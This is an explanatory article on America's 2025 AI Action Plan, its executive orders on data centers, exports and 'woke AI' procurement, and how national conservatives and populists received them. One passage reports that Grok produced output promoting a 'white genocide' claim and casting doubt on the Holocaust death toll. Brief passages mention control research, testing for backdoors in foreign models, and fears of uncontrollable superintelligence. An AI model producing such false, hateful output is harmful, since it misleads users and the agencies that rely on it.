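# America's AI Action Plan of 2025 and how national conservatives received it

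## What the Action Plan and its orders on data centers and exports say

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is the Trump administration's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The administration published it on July 23, 2025, the same day President Donald Trump signed three accompanying executive orders on data centers, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, most of which aim to speed up AI development and keep the United States ahead of China. Some conservatives welcomed the plan and orders for supporting industry and politically neutral AI, while populists and national conservatives attacked them as a gift to Big Tech at the expense of workers, the states, and human dignity.

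### Origin and launch

The plan goes back to January 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump gave his science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". They also had to review everything agencies had done under President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, number 14110, and identify any actions that stood in the way of the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on January 20 through a separate order, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

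The White House then asked for public comments. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, notes that it received more than 10,000. The plan came out 181 days after the January order, under the names of the men who held the three posts: Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist, produced it over six months with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* credits Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the main staff drafter.

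The launch was a live podcast in Washington's Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, hosted by *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Vice President JD Vance spoke, as did the chief executives of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. One of Sacks's co-hosts, the investor David Friedberg, told the audience that AI is "not destroying jobs", Goldman reported. Trump arrived in the late afternoon to speak and sign the orders. The official record of Trump's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) indexes the people he named, who include several technology executives and investors but no union leader.

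### The tech right, the populist right and national conservatism

The *tech right* consists of the investors, founders and officials from the technology industry who joined Trump's coalition and want fast AI development with few rules. The writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term in 2023 for figures such as Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Sacks, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). The *populist right* speaks for ordinary workers against corporate and political elites. Its best-known voice is Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The American Conservative's *MAGA Must Resolve Tech vs. Populist Tensions* describes its base as mostly working-class whites who blame globalization and mass migration for the ruin of their communities.

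*National conservatism* overlaps with populism but is more of an intellectual movement, and it puts nation, family, religion and domestic industry ahead of free markets. It emerged in 2019 around the Edmund Burke Foundation, according to *The Poverty of National Conservativism* in The National Interest, and its main gathering is the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon. In the movement's 2022 statement of principles, *National Conservatism*, Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues write that "the free market cannot be absolute", recommend leaving power to the states, and condemn crony capitalism, which they define as "the selective promotion of corporate profit-making by organs of state power". They also want the government to nurture defense industries and fund research on a Cold War scale. A national conservative could therefore cite the statement for or against a federal AI program.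 The signers included Peter Thiel, the technology investor, and Russ Vought, whom Trump put in charge of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2025.

In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, delivered in March 2025, Vance (2025) told technology investors and founders that he was "a proud member of both tribes", the tech right and the populist right. He argued that cash machines had made bank tellers more productive instead of abolishing them, and that AI would do the same for other workers. The real enemy of workers and inventors, he said, was cheap labor, whether abroad or imported. Yet in January he had told a television program that big tech "does have too much power", as the R Street Institute noted in *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?* The historian Walter Russell Mead thinks the alliance is less odd than it looks. In *The Rise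 of the Tech Hamiltonians*, he argues that since the 1850s the Republican Party has thrived when it brought together big business and angry populists, as when a Republican Congress gave farmers free land while backing the railroads.

### What a plan can do and what an order can do

The Action Plan's recommendations are not binding. Each chapter closes with a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, told clients that the goals were "nonbinding". Some recommendations are worded more strongly, such as one to "mandate" that agencies give access to advanced language models to every employee whose work could benefit. But to follow any recommendation, an agency needs a power that Congress has already granted, such as the power to write a rule or set the terms of a grant.

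An executive order is a signed presidential instruction that federal agencies must follow within existing law. Trump's orders on data centers and exports include the usual limits: agencies carry them out as far as the law and available money allow, and no private party can sue to enforce them. Overriding state law with federal law, called preemption, generally requires an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one.

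Trump immediately turned the plan's recommendations on three subjects into executive orders. Executive Order 14318 covers data centers, Executive Order 14319 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and neutral, and Executive Order 14320 covers exports.

### Innovation: state laws, federal regulators and workers

The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its first chapter, on red tape, includes the passage that later caused the most trouble, which concerns state AI laws. The White House wants to keep AI-related federal money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". In the same sentence, it promises to leave states free to enact "prudent" laws that do not hold innovation back too much.

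The Action Plan directs OMB, Vought's office, to work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary programs, in which the agency chooses who gets the money. Those agencies should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit the funding if the state's rules may hinder its effectiveness. This test is narrower than the opening sentence suggests, because it ties the penalty to the particular grant rather than to the state's laws at large. But the plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so the officials who award the money would decide which laws are which.

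In his speech on the day of the launch, Trump went further than the plan's text. "We need one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states," he said, as Spokane Public Radio (2025) reported. In December 2025 he issued a separate order on the subject, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Action Plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. A finding that they do could support an argument for preempting those rules without a new law from Congress. The plan calls for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency, began under Biden, to make sure that none rests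 on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The review would extend to existing FTC final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, which the government would seek to modify or set aside where appropriate.

The chapter on labor opens with the claim that the administration "supports a worker-first AI agenda", and the introduction promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. The recommendations underneath concern measurement and training:

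- The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department's statistical agencies would use data they already collect to study AI's effects on jobs and wages.
- A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department would publish recurring analyses and plan for a range of scenarios, from small effects to large ones.
- The Labor Department would pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI, from "available discretionary funding, where appropriate".
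- The Treasury would clarify that employers can reimburse many kinds of AI training tax-free.

The plan provides no new money for any of this and proposes nothing that would slow an employer who wants to automate. The government itself intends to automate quickly. The plan's chapter on the Defense Department recommends a list of priority tasks for automation, and once the department has automated one, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as fast as practicable. The two passages can be consistent if displaced staff move to better work, as Vance's story about the bank tellers predicts, but the plan gives little other reason to expect that they will.

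### The safety provisions

On publication day, Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry "to move as rapidly as it wants", in contrast to Biden's focus on safety. This is a fair description of the regulatory chapters, since the White House proposes no license or mandatory safety test for AI developers. But the plan also contains a good deal about safety that short summaries tend to leave out.

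America's AI Action Plan acknowledges at the start of one chapter that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems" (the most advanced ones) "are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model risky to rely on in war or wherever else lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommends a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. The program would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail.

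Another chapter of the plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, lead evaluations of finished frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasons that because American models are ahead, the dangers found in them show what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also examine adversaries' models for backdoors, meaning hidden ways in. It would test American models "in partnership with" their developers, but the plan gives it no power to make a company hand over a model.

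The firmest of these recommendations deals with DNA. Commercial suppliers make genetic sequences to order, and a malicious customer might use AI to design a dangerous pathogen and order parts of it from them. The White House would require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. It would enforce this requirement rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also be able to share data about suspicious customers, so that a customer rejected by one company cannot simply order from another. The requirement leaves a gap because it does not cover private buyers without federal research funding.

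### Infrastructure and Executive Order 14318

The second pillar rests on the claim that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. Its slogan is "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House sees permitting as the main obstacle, above all the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. It recommends new "categorical exclusions" for data centers, which exempt types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment from the long study. The plan also calls on agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centers and the power plants that supply them.

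Trump made much of this binding the same day in Executive Order 14318, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order applies to any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. It also covers what such centers depend on: transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines, nuclear and coal equipment, chips, network gear. To get the benefits, a project must "qualify", and it can do so in any one of four ways:

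- the sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load;
- the project protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

A project can therefore qualify without a $500 million commitment. A data center large enough to fall under the order will almost always qualify on its electrical load alone, so the spending threshold matters mainly for supporting projects, such as a turbine factory or a pipeline. Under the fourth route, a cabinet secretary can designate any other project in these categories as qualifying.

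The Commerce Department must launch an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a plant produces). Federal money can itself trigger a NEPA review. To keep projects moving quickly, Trump told agencies to presume that the government lacks substantial control over a project when federal aid covers less than half of its cost, so the aid alone does not trigger a review.

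The order also set deadlines for ideas that the plan had left vague. The plan suggests that agencies "explore the need" for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, and the order gave the Army, which handles such permits, 180 days to review whether one is necessary. Agencies had 10 days to list existing NEPA exclusions that could help. The Environmental Protection Agency must help speed up permits by changing its rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic waste laws, and must identify polluted former industrial sites that builders could reuse. Wildlife officials are to consider the next ten years of common construction activities together instead of project by project. The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department may lease out parts of military bases through a competitive process.

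Section 4 revokes Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which Biden issued on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office. Some summaries wrongly call it an earlier Trump order.

### Exports and Executive Order 14320

Under the plan's third pillar, the White House wants to sell American AI to allies and keep it from rivals. It wants every country "willing to join America's AI alliance" to be able to buy the full set of chips, models, software and standards, because it expects countries that cannot get them from the United States to turn to China.

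The Action Plan would tighten export controls on rivals in specific areas. For advanced AI chips, it focuses on enforcement. The White House would explore building location checks into the chips and have the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to trace smuggling. The plan also proposes new restrictions on the components of chipmaking machines. Washington and its allies already control the major machines but not many of their parts. Allies that sell China what American firms may not would face pressure, including tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The plan does not settle which chips, if any, American companies may sell to China.

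In Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. The department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages, each with hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centers, list the federal help it wants, and comply with export controls.

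The commerce secretary selects the packages in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. A selected package gets priority access to federal direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. A group under Secretary of State Rubio, one of the plan's three signers, coordinates this support. Applicants must describe how much of their hardware comes from American factories, but Trump set no minimum share.

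## The order against "woke AI" and the conservative case for the plan

The third order that Trump signed on July 23, 2025, Executive Order 14319, was published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applied to AI models an old complaint on the right about technology companies, which began with bans and hidden posts on social media. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, told The Verge's Nguyen in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that many on the right had long believed the industry was "colluding against conservatives to silence conservative ideas", and that for a long time they were correct.

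### What Executive Order 14319 requires

Trump begins with three incidents and does not name the companies involved. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a label he uses broadly to include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

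The order leaves alone what companies sell to the public, which Trump writes the government should be "hesitant to regulate". It governs what the government buys. Agencies may buy only those large language models (LLMs), meaning AI models trained on very large amounts of text that answer prompts in ordinary language, whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking*: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
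- *Ideological neutrality*: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A model may write a socialist's campaign speech on request, and a developer may give its model a point of view if it discloses that view. Trump told OMB to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the specifications for how the model should behave, test results or similar documents. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

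OMB also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations. Other new contracts must require the vendor to pay for decommissioning the model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period.

### How OMB applied the order

Trump gave OMB 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance came three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, when Vought (2025) signed memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

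Vought copied the two principles into his memorandum but cut "such as DEI" from the phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" in the second. His memorandum does not mention DEI at all. This makes little legal difference, because DEI was only an example in Trump's version and a memorandum cannot amend an executive order. But contracting staff who work from Vought's text have a politically neutral test, which a chatbot that promoted white nationalism would fail as clearly as one that promoted critical race theory.

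An agency buying an LLM must ask every vendor for four things, three of them documents:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides;
- a channel for complaints about answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

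An agency that wants more assurance can ask for further disclosures, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, the results of tests for political bias, and any training that took place abroad. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that question covers American state laws as well as European or Chinese ones.

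The guidance weakens the order somewhat by making disclosure of the system prompt optional. Trump named the prompt first among the documents a vendor could disclose to show where its model's judgments come from, yet an agency can now buy a chatbot without seeing it. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to request, although two of the three incidents Trump cited involved pictures.

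Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a process for their staff to report biased answers. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The order has no expiry date, but the memorandum lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

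### What happens when an agency buys a chatbot

The most detailed example of the rules in use is the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. The letter includes a ready-made contract clause but for now excludes the contracts under which outside organizations manage and operate the department's sites.

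Suppose the department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy policy. Before the department invites bids, the office that wants the chatbot assesses the tool's likely impact, including privacy, security and the need for bias tests. In the invitation, the department sets minimum levels of accuracy and asks each bidder for a plan to test for and reduce bias. The winner must supply the documents on OMB's list, warn the department before making important changes to the model, and run regular bias tests. Some of these tests use "prompt pairs", in which a tester might ask for the best case for a carbon tax, then the best case against it, and compare the answers.

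The Energy Department defines neutrality more fully than Trump or Vought did. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint".

Suppose a user asks for a neutral summary of the carbon tax debate, gets only the arguments in favor, and reports it. The vendor must log and address the complaint, but one slanted answer would probably not break the contract. If the department finds "material instances of systematic bias", the vendor must fix them at its own expense. If the department concludes that the vendor has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice with a deadline for a corrective plan. A vendor that misses the deadline may lose payment, have parts of its system suspended, get a bad mark in its performance record, or lose the contract.

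The clause does not mention decommissioning costs, even though Trump told agencies to include them in every new LLM contract as far as the law allows. The omission could matter a good deal because some vendors charge the government almost nothing. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. A vendor on such terms would lose little if an agency withheld payment, but having to pay to remove its model from the agency's systems could be expensive.

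### Objections to the neutrality standard

Critics objected at once that Trump had not defined the bias he was banning. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that the vagueness leaves developers guessing, invites officials to punish opinions they dislike, and violates the First Amendment. Its best example is Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He accused the companies of disregarding "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is largely a matter of judgment, and an official who shared Bailey's view and controlled a contract could treat an unwelcome opinion as a factual error. Brookings adds that Google or Microsoft can bear the legal risk more easily than a startup can.

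The reply, based on the order's text, is that Trump preferred disclosure to dictating content. He told OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and to leave vendors room for different approaches. A company can also sell the government one model and the public another, so Brookings goes too far when it compares the policy to China's, which requires AI to follow the Communist Party's ideology. But disclosure only partly answers the objection, because it shows what a developer meant to build in, and someone must still judge whether the model's answers are true and balanced. Under the Energy Department's clause, the department makes that judgment, so a vendor that has published its system prompt can still lose its contract over what its chatbot writes.

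Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the principles but thinks the administration does too little to enforce them. Vendors test their own models, decide how much detail to put in their documents, and receive complaints about their own products. She points out that OMB's earlier memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation, while Vought's does not mention it. The Energy Department's letter refers to independent testing, but its contract clause leaves the vendor to run the tests.

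Grok is the hardest case so far because its alleged bias comes from the right. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned OMB that Grok had produced output promoting the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and casting doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of the model, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but according to Hickok, the administration had not imposed any as of March 25, 2026.

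### Trump's case: jobs, energy and China

In his launch speech, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, Trump called for "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty in Silicon Valley". He accused technology companies of building factories in China and hiring workers in India while censoring Americans at home. The companies would get fast permits, a full and immediate tax write-off for new factories and equipment, and a single federal standard for AI. In return, he asked them to put America first, saying "That's all we ask." A national conservative could approve of the idea that companies owe the nation something, but Trump set no terms for them to meet.

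He promised "lots of blue collar jobs" for electricians, heating and cooling technicians, and energy workers. As evidence, he cited the $320 billion or more that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing in data centers and other AI infrastructure that year, and $92 billion in energy and data center projects announced in Pennsylvania. These figures measure spending rather than jobs, and building a data center takes many more people than running one.

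The energy argument was more concrete, because AI needs so much electricity that it creates work for industries Trump's voters already cared about. Trump said that China added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States in Biden's last year, and he promised to add at least as much as China. Companies could build their own gas, coal or nuclear power plants and sell the surplus to the grid. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* quoted the Oil and Gas Workers Association: "Demand = Drilling … Drilling = Jobs".

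Trump also cited China to justify several policies that populists would otherwise have been reluctant to accept. He argued that American companies cannot pay for every book and article used to train their models, because Chinese companies do not. He defended looser export rules with the plan's argument about losing buyers to China. Kratsios told reporters that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable", according to Fox News.

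### Vance's attempt to reconcile the two camps

Vance had made a more careful argument before the plan existed. In Paris in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A journalist suggested that the speech had exposed a tension between techno-optimists and populists. Vance replied in the March speech in which he claimed to belong to both tribes. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* described the March speech as an attempt to reconcile the Musk and Bannon factions.

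In that speech, Vance blamed globalization for the troubles of both camps. He said American leaders had assumed that the country could keep designing products while poorer countries made them. But the countries that did the manufacturing got good at design too, he argued, because designers and factories share knowledge and sometimes employees. He said the United States once built three Liberty ships every two days and now builds about five commercial ships a year. He also argued that cheap labor had let companies put off innovating. He proposed combining the tariffs and strict immigration enforcement that populists wanted with the tax cuts and deregulation that the technology industry wanted. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, wrote favorably about the speech, describing it as a plan to free American innovation "without further dispossessing and deracinating American workers".

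Vance took the populists' main fear seriously. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017 where he said he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, even if someone replaced their income. A technology executive told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that sense of purpose. Vance told the story to show how badly some of the industry's leaders misunderstood work. He also quoted Pope John Paul II and argued that technology should enhance the value of labor rather than supplant it.

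By that standard, Vance's argument has a weak point, because a company that can no longer hire cheaply may buy machines that replace its workers rather than help them. Vance predicted that companies would buy machines that help workers, but one of his own examples is closer to replacement. He noted that higher wages at McDonald's mean more ordering kiosks, and he called innovation without cheap labor "a good thing". He proposed nothing to steer companies toward either kind of machine.

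### Sankar at NatCon 5

Shyam Sankar made the optimistic case to national conservatives at NatCon 5 in September 2025. He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military and to industry, and Trump had thanked him by name at the plan's launch. Nguyen reports that Sankar argued technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. He called AI "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could spread American values.

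When an audience member attacked the industry as godless and hostile to humanity, Sankar partly agreed. He said people in Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with a belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI that could match people at almost any mental task. But he denied that AI had to lead to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human limits, including death. He saw AI as a tool for Americans "rolling up their sleeves". His answer gave national conservatives a way to reject the beliefs of some AI developers while still supporting the technology.

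Sankar has made the economic side of his argument mostly in interviews and company remarks. AI "is giving the American worker superpowers", he said when Palantir reported its results in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, he attacked a "doomerism narrative" from Silicon Valley and Wall Street, and said that AI was adding jobs at submarine suppliers. He gave his fullest example to Fox News in 2026, describing a wire factory run by a former enlisted Navy man with no special credentials. Sankar said the factory had used AI to raise its yields by 50% and cut machine downtime by 20%. He argued that if American workers became 50 times more productive, it would be profitable to bring work back from China.

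The factory shows how AI can make a skilled worker without a degree more valuable, which is the outcome populists want. But it is one example, from a man whose company sells this kind of software, and a 50% improvement is far short of a 50-fold one. If one American could do the work of 50 people, the country could regain a great deal of production but very few of the lost jobs, so Sankar's case is stronger on industrial capacity and defense than on employment.

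### Who on the right praised the plan

The day after the launch, the White House published more than 50 endorsements, most of them from companies and trade groups. The endorsement closest to national conservatism came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose president, Kevin Roberts, spoke at NatCon 5. Wesley Hodges, who directed Heritage's technology center, called the plan "a call for a new industrial renaissance". He praised its support for data centers, energy and chip factories, its stand against ideological bias, and its concern for working families.

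The free-market groups on the list liked the plan for a different reason. They expected the government to do less. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, was glad to see the American people and "not bureaucrats" in charge of AI. The James Madison Institute told state lawmakers to copy the plan and root out AI regulation "even in red states", which is hard to reconcile with the national conservatives' wish to leave power to the states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that "the freedom to innovate and invest is the key to winning" against China. Hodges, by contrast, praised the administration for leading "an ambitious strategy" to build up American industry.

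Outside Heritage, national conservatives seem to have rarely praised the plan, even though many of them shared its industrial aims. At NatCon 5, Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia called for rebuilding American industry and "unleashing the energy" to power it, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Fred Bauer, writing in UnHerd (2025), divided the conference into "dynamists", who see technology as a source of national strength, and "preservationists", who fear what it does to human dignity. He thought the movement needed both, since it could not rebuild industry without new technology. But Nguyen found very few attendees who saw AI as good overall. The two she named were Sankar, a technology executive, and Ball, a drafter of the plan.

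## The populist and national-conservative case against the plan

Few right-wing critics of AI policy in 2025 discussed the Action Plan's text. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to an executive order, Steve Bannon opposed the attempt to build machines smarter than people, and Senator Josh Hawley criticized the beliefs of the people building them. Their objections are still relevant to the plan because the White House wants to speed up the industry they distrust, though the plan addresses only some of their arguments.

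### Greene on water, power and the states

Greene, a Georgia Republican and until then one of Trump's most loyal supporters in Congress, posted her objections on X on July 24, the day after the signing. She wrote that competing with China "does not mean become like China", according to Baio's *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan*. She feared that the government would threaten states' rights, replace human jobs "on mass scale" and endanger the water supply.

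Greene's post criticized "the AI EO" without saying which executive order she meant. E&E News' *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts* identifies it as the data center order, which fits her worry about water. But she also wrote that the order threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI. That threat is in the Action Plan, not in any of the three orders, so she was in effect objecting to both the order and the plan.

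Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI software company, calls the water problem "essentially fake" in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He estimates that American data centers use 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day, about 0.2% of national consumption, and that most of it goes to uses other than AI. A national average does not answer Greene's question about the supplies near large data centers, and Stokes concedes that location matters. The plan sets no limit on the water a data center may use.

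Stokes takes electricity more seriously. Data centers used more than 4% of the country's power in 2024, and he cites a projection that their consumption will more than double by 2030. Household bills rose from $114 a month in 2014 to $142 in 2024, and he blames aging infrastructure for most of the increase so far. The White House's answer is to build more power plants and transmission lines, but it offers nearby residents no new say over where these are built. Trump's order leaves local zoning alone, so a county can still refuse a data center on private land, but it has less control over one on federal land.

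Greene's states' rights objection continued a fight from earlier that summer. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Greene voted for the bill and later said she had not known the provision was there. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. To the provision's opponents, the plan's recommendation on funding looked like another way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

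Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute defended the recommendation in the Washington Examiner's *Two cheers for Trump’s AI action plan* (2025). He called it a "justified shot across the bow" of states such as California, where only the governor's veto had stopped a strict AI safety bill. But Republican states regulate AI too, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ten-year ban would have undone child protections her legislature had just passed. The plan would do much less than that ban, but officials could still count a law like hers as "burdensome" because the White House did not define the word.

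### Bannon on superintelligence

Bannon's main fear is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He was warning about it before the plan existed, and Salon's *Summoning the demon* (June 2025) quotes him calling the heads of leading AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". In the days after Greene's post, he compared the pursuit of superintelligence to "summoning the demon", according to a Politico report quoted in Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'*. Elon Musk had used the same image in 2014. Politico presented the remark as part of a backlash against the plan, but Bannon was talking about the technology rather than any of the plan's recommendations.

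Bannon argues that superintelligence would be irreversible. "You can't unwind this," he told Stokes. He also sees a threat to self-government, and asked Stokes, "Who controls the country?" In his closing remarks at NatCon 5, he called AI "a bottomless pit" and said he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. The crowd applauded. Bannon is at least as tough on China as the White House. At the same conference, he called for the United States to cut its economic ties with China "starting tomorrow morning", The Daily Signal reported.

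The plan's research on control and tests for security risks partly address the first argument, but the plan contains no discussion of superintelligence. On the day of its release, Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, credited the White House with not pretending to have a blueprint for "navigating a world of superintelligence". Rosen, who likes most of the plan and thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, faulted it for not addressing the worst case. He wanted AI companies to build in some form of "kill switch". Stokes, a Christian who does not believe in superintelligence, compares talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

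### Hawley on the common man

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the critics' fullest argument on September 4, the last day of NatCon 5. Later that day, Trump hosted a dinner a few blocks away for about two dozen technology leaders, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg seated next to him, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

Hawley's prepared text was about transhumanism, which he called the religion and ideology behind the race for AI. It did not mention the Action Plan or the orders. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home still mortal. Hawley drew the moral that human dignity is bound up with human frailty. He then turned to the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in the 1950s and wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley focused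 on the words "a few of us" and argued that people who want to escape ordinary human limits look down on those who live within them, such as farmers and construction workers.

Hawley argued that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" because the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. In his view, transhumanism denies that worth by treating ordinary people as something to improve on or replace, and AI threatens their liberty by giving more power to companies that already track what people do and decide what they see. AI also threatens their jobs, and Hawley thinks a man without work is not free, since he cannot support a family or depend on himself. Hawley cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of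 work "near instantly".

The part about jobs and power does not depend on the part about transhumanism. A trucker replaced by a self-driving truck is out of work whether or not the founder of the company hopes to live forever. Hawley more or less granted this when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". He then made four sets of proposals:

- *Work*: only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, give advice on critical medical treatments, or act as legal agents.
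- *Data*: Americans should have property rights in some of their data and be able to sue companies that use it. Congress should repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.
- *Oversight*: companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government should inspect all frontier AI systems. Chatbots should meet strict technical standards to protect minors, and perhaps check users' ages.
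- *States*: Congress should not stop states from acting first.

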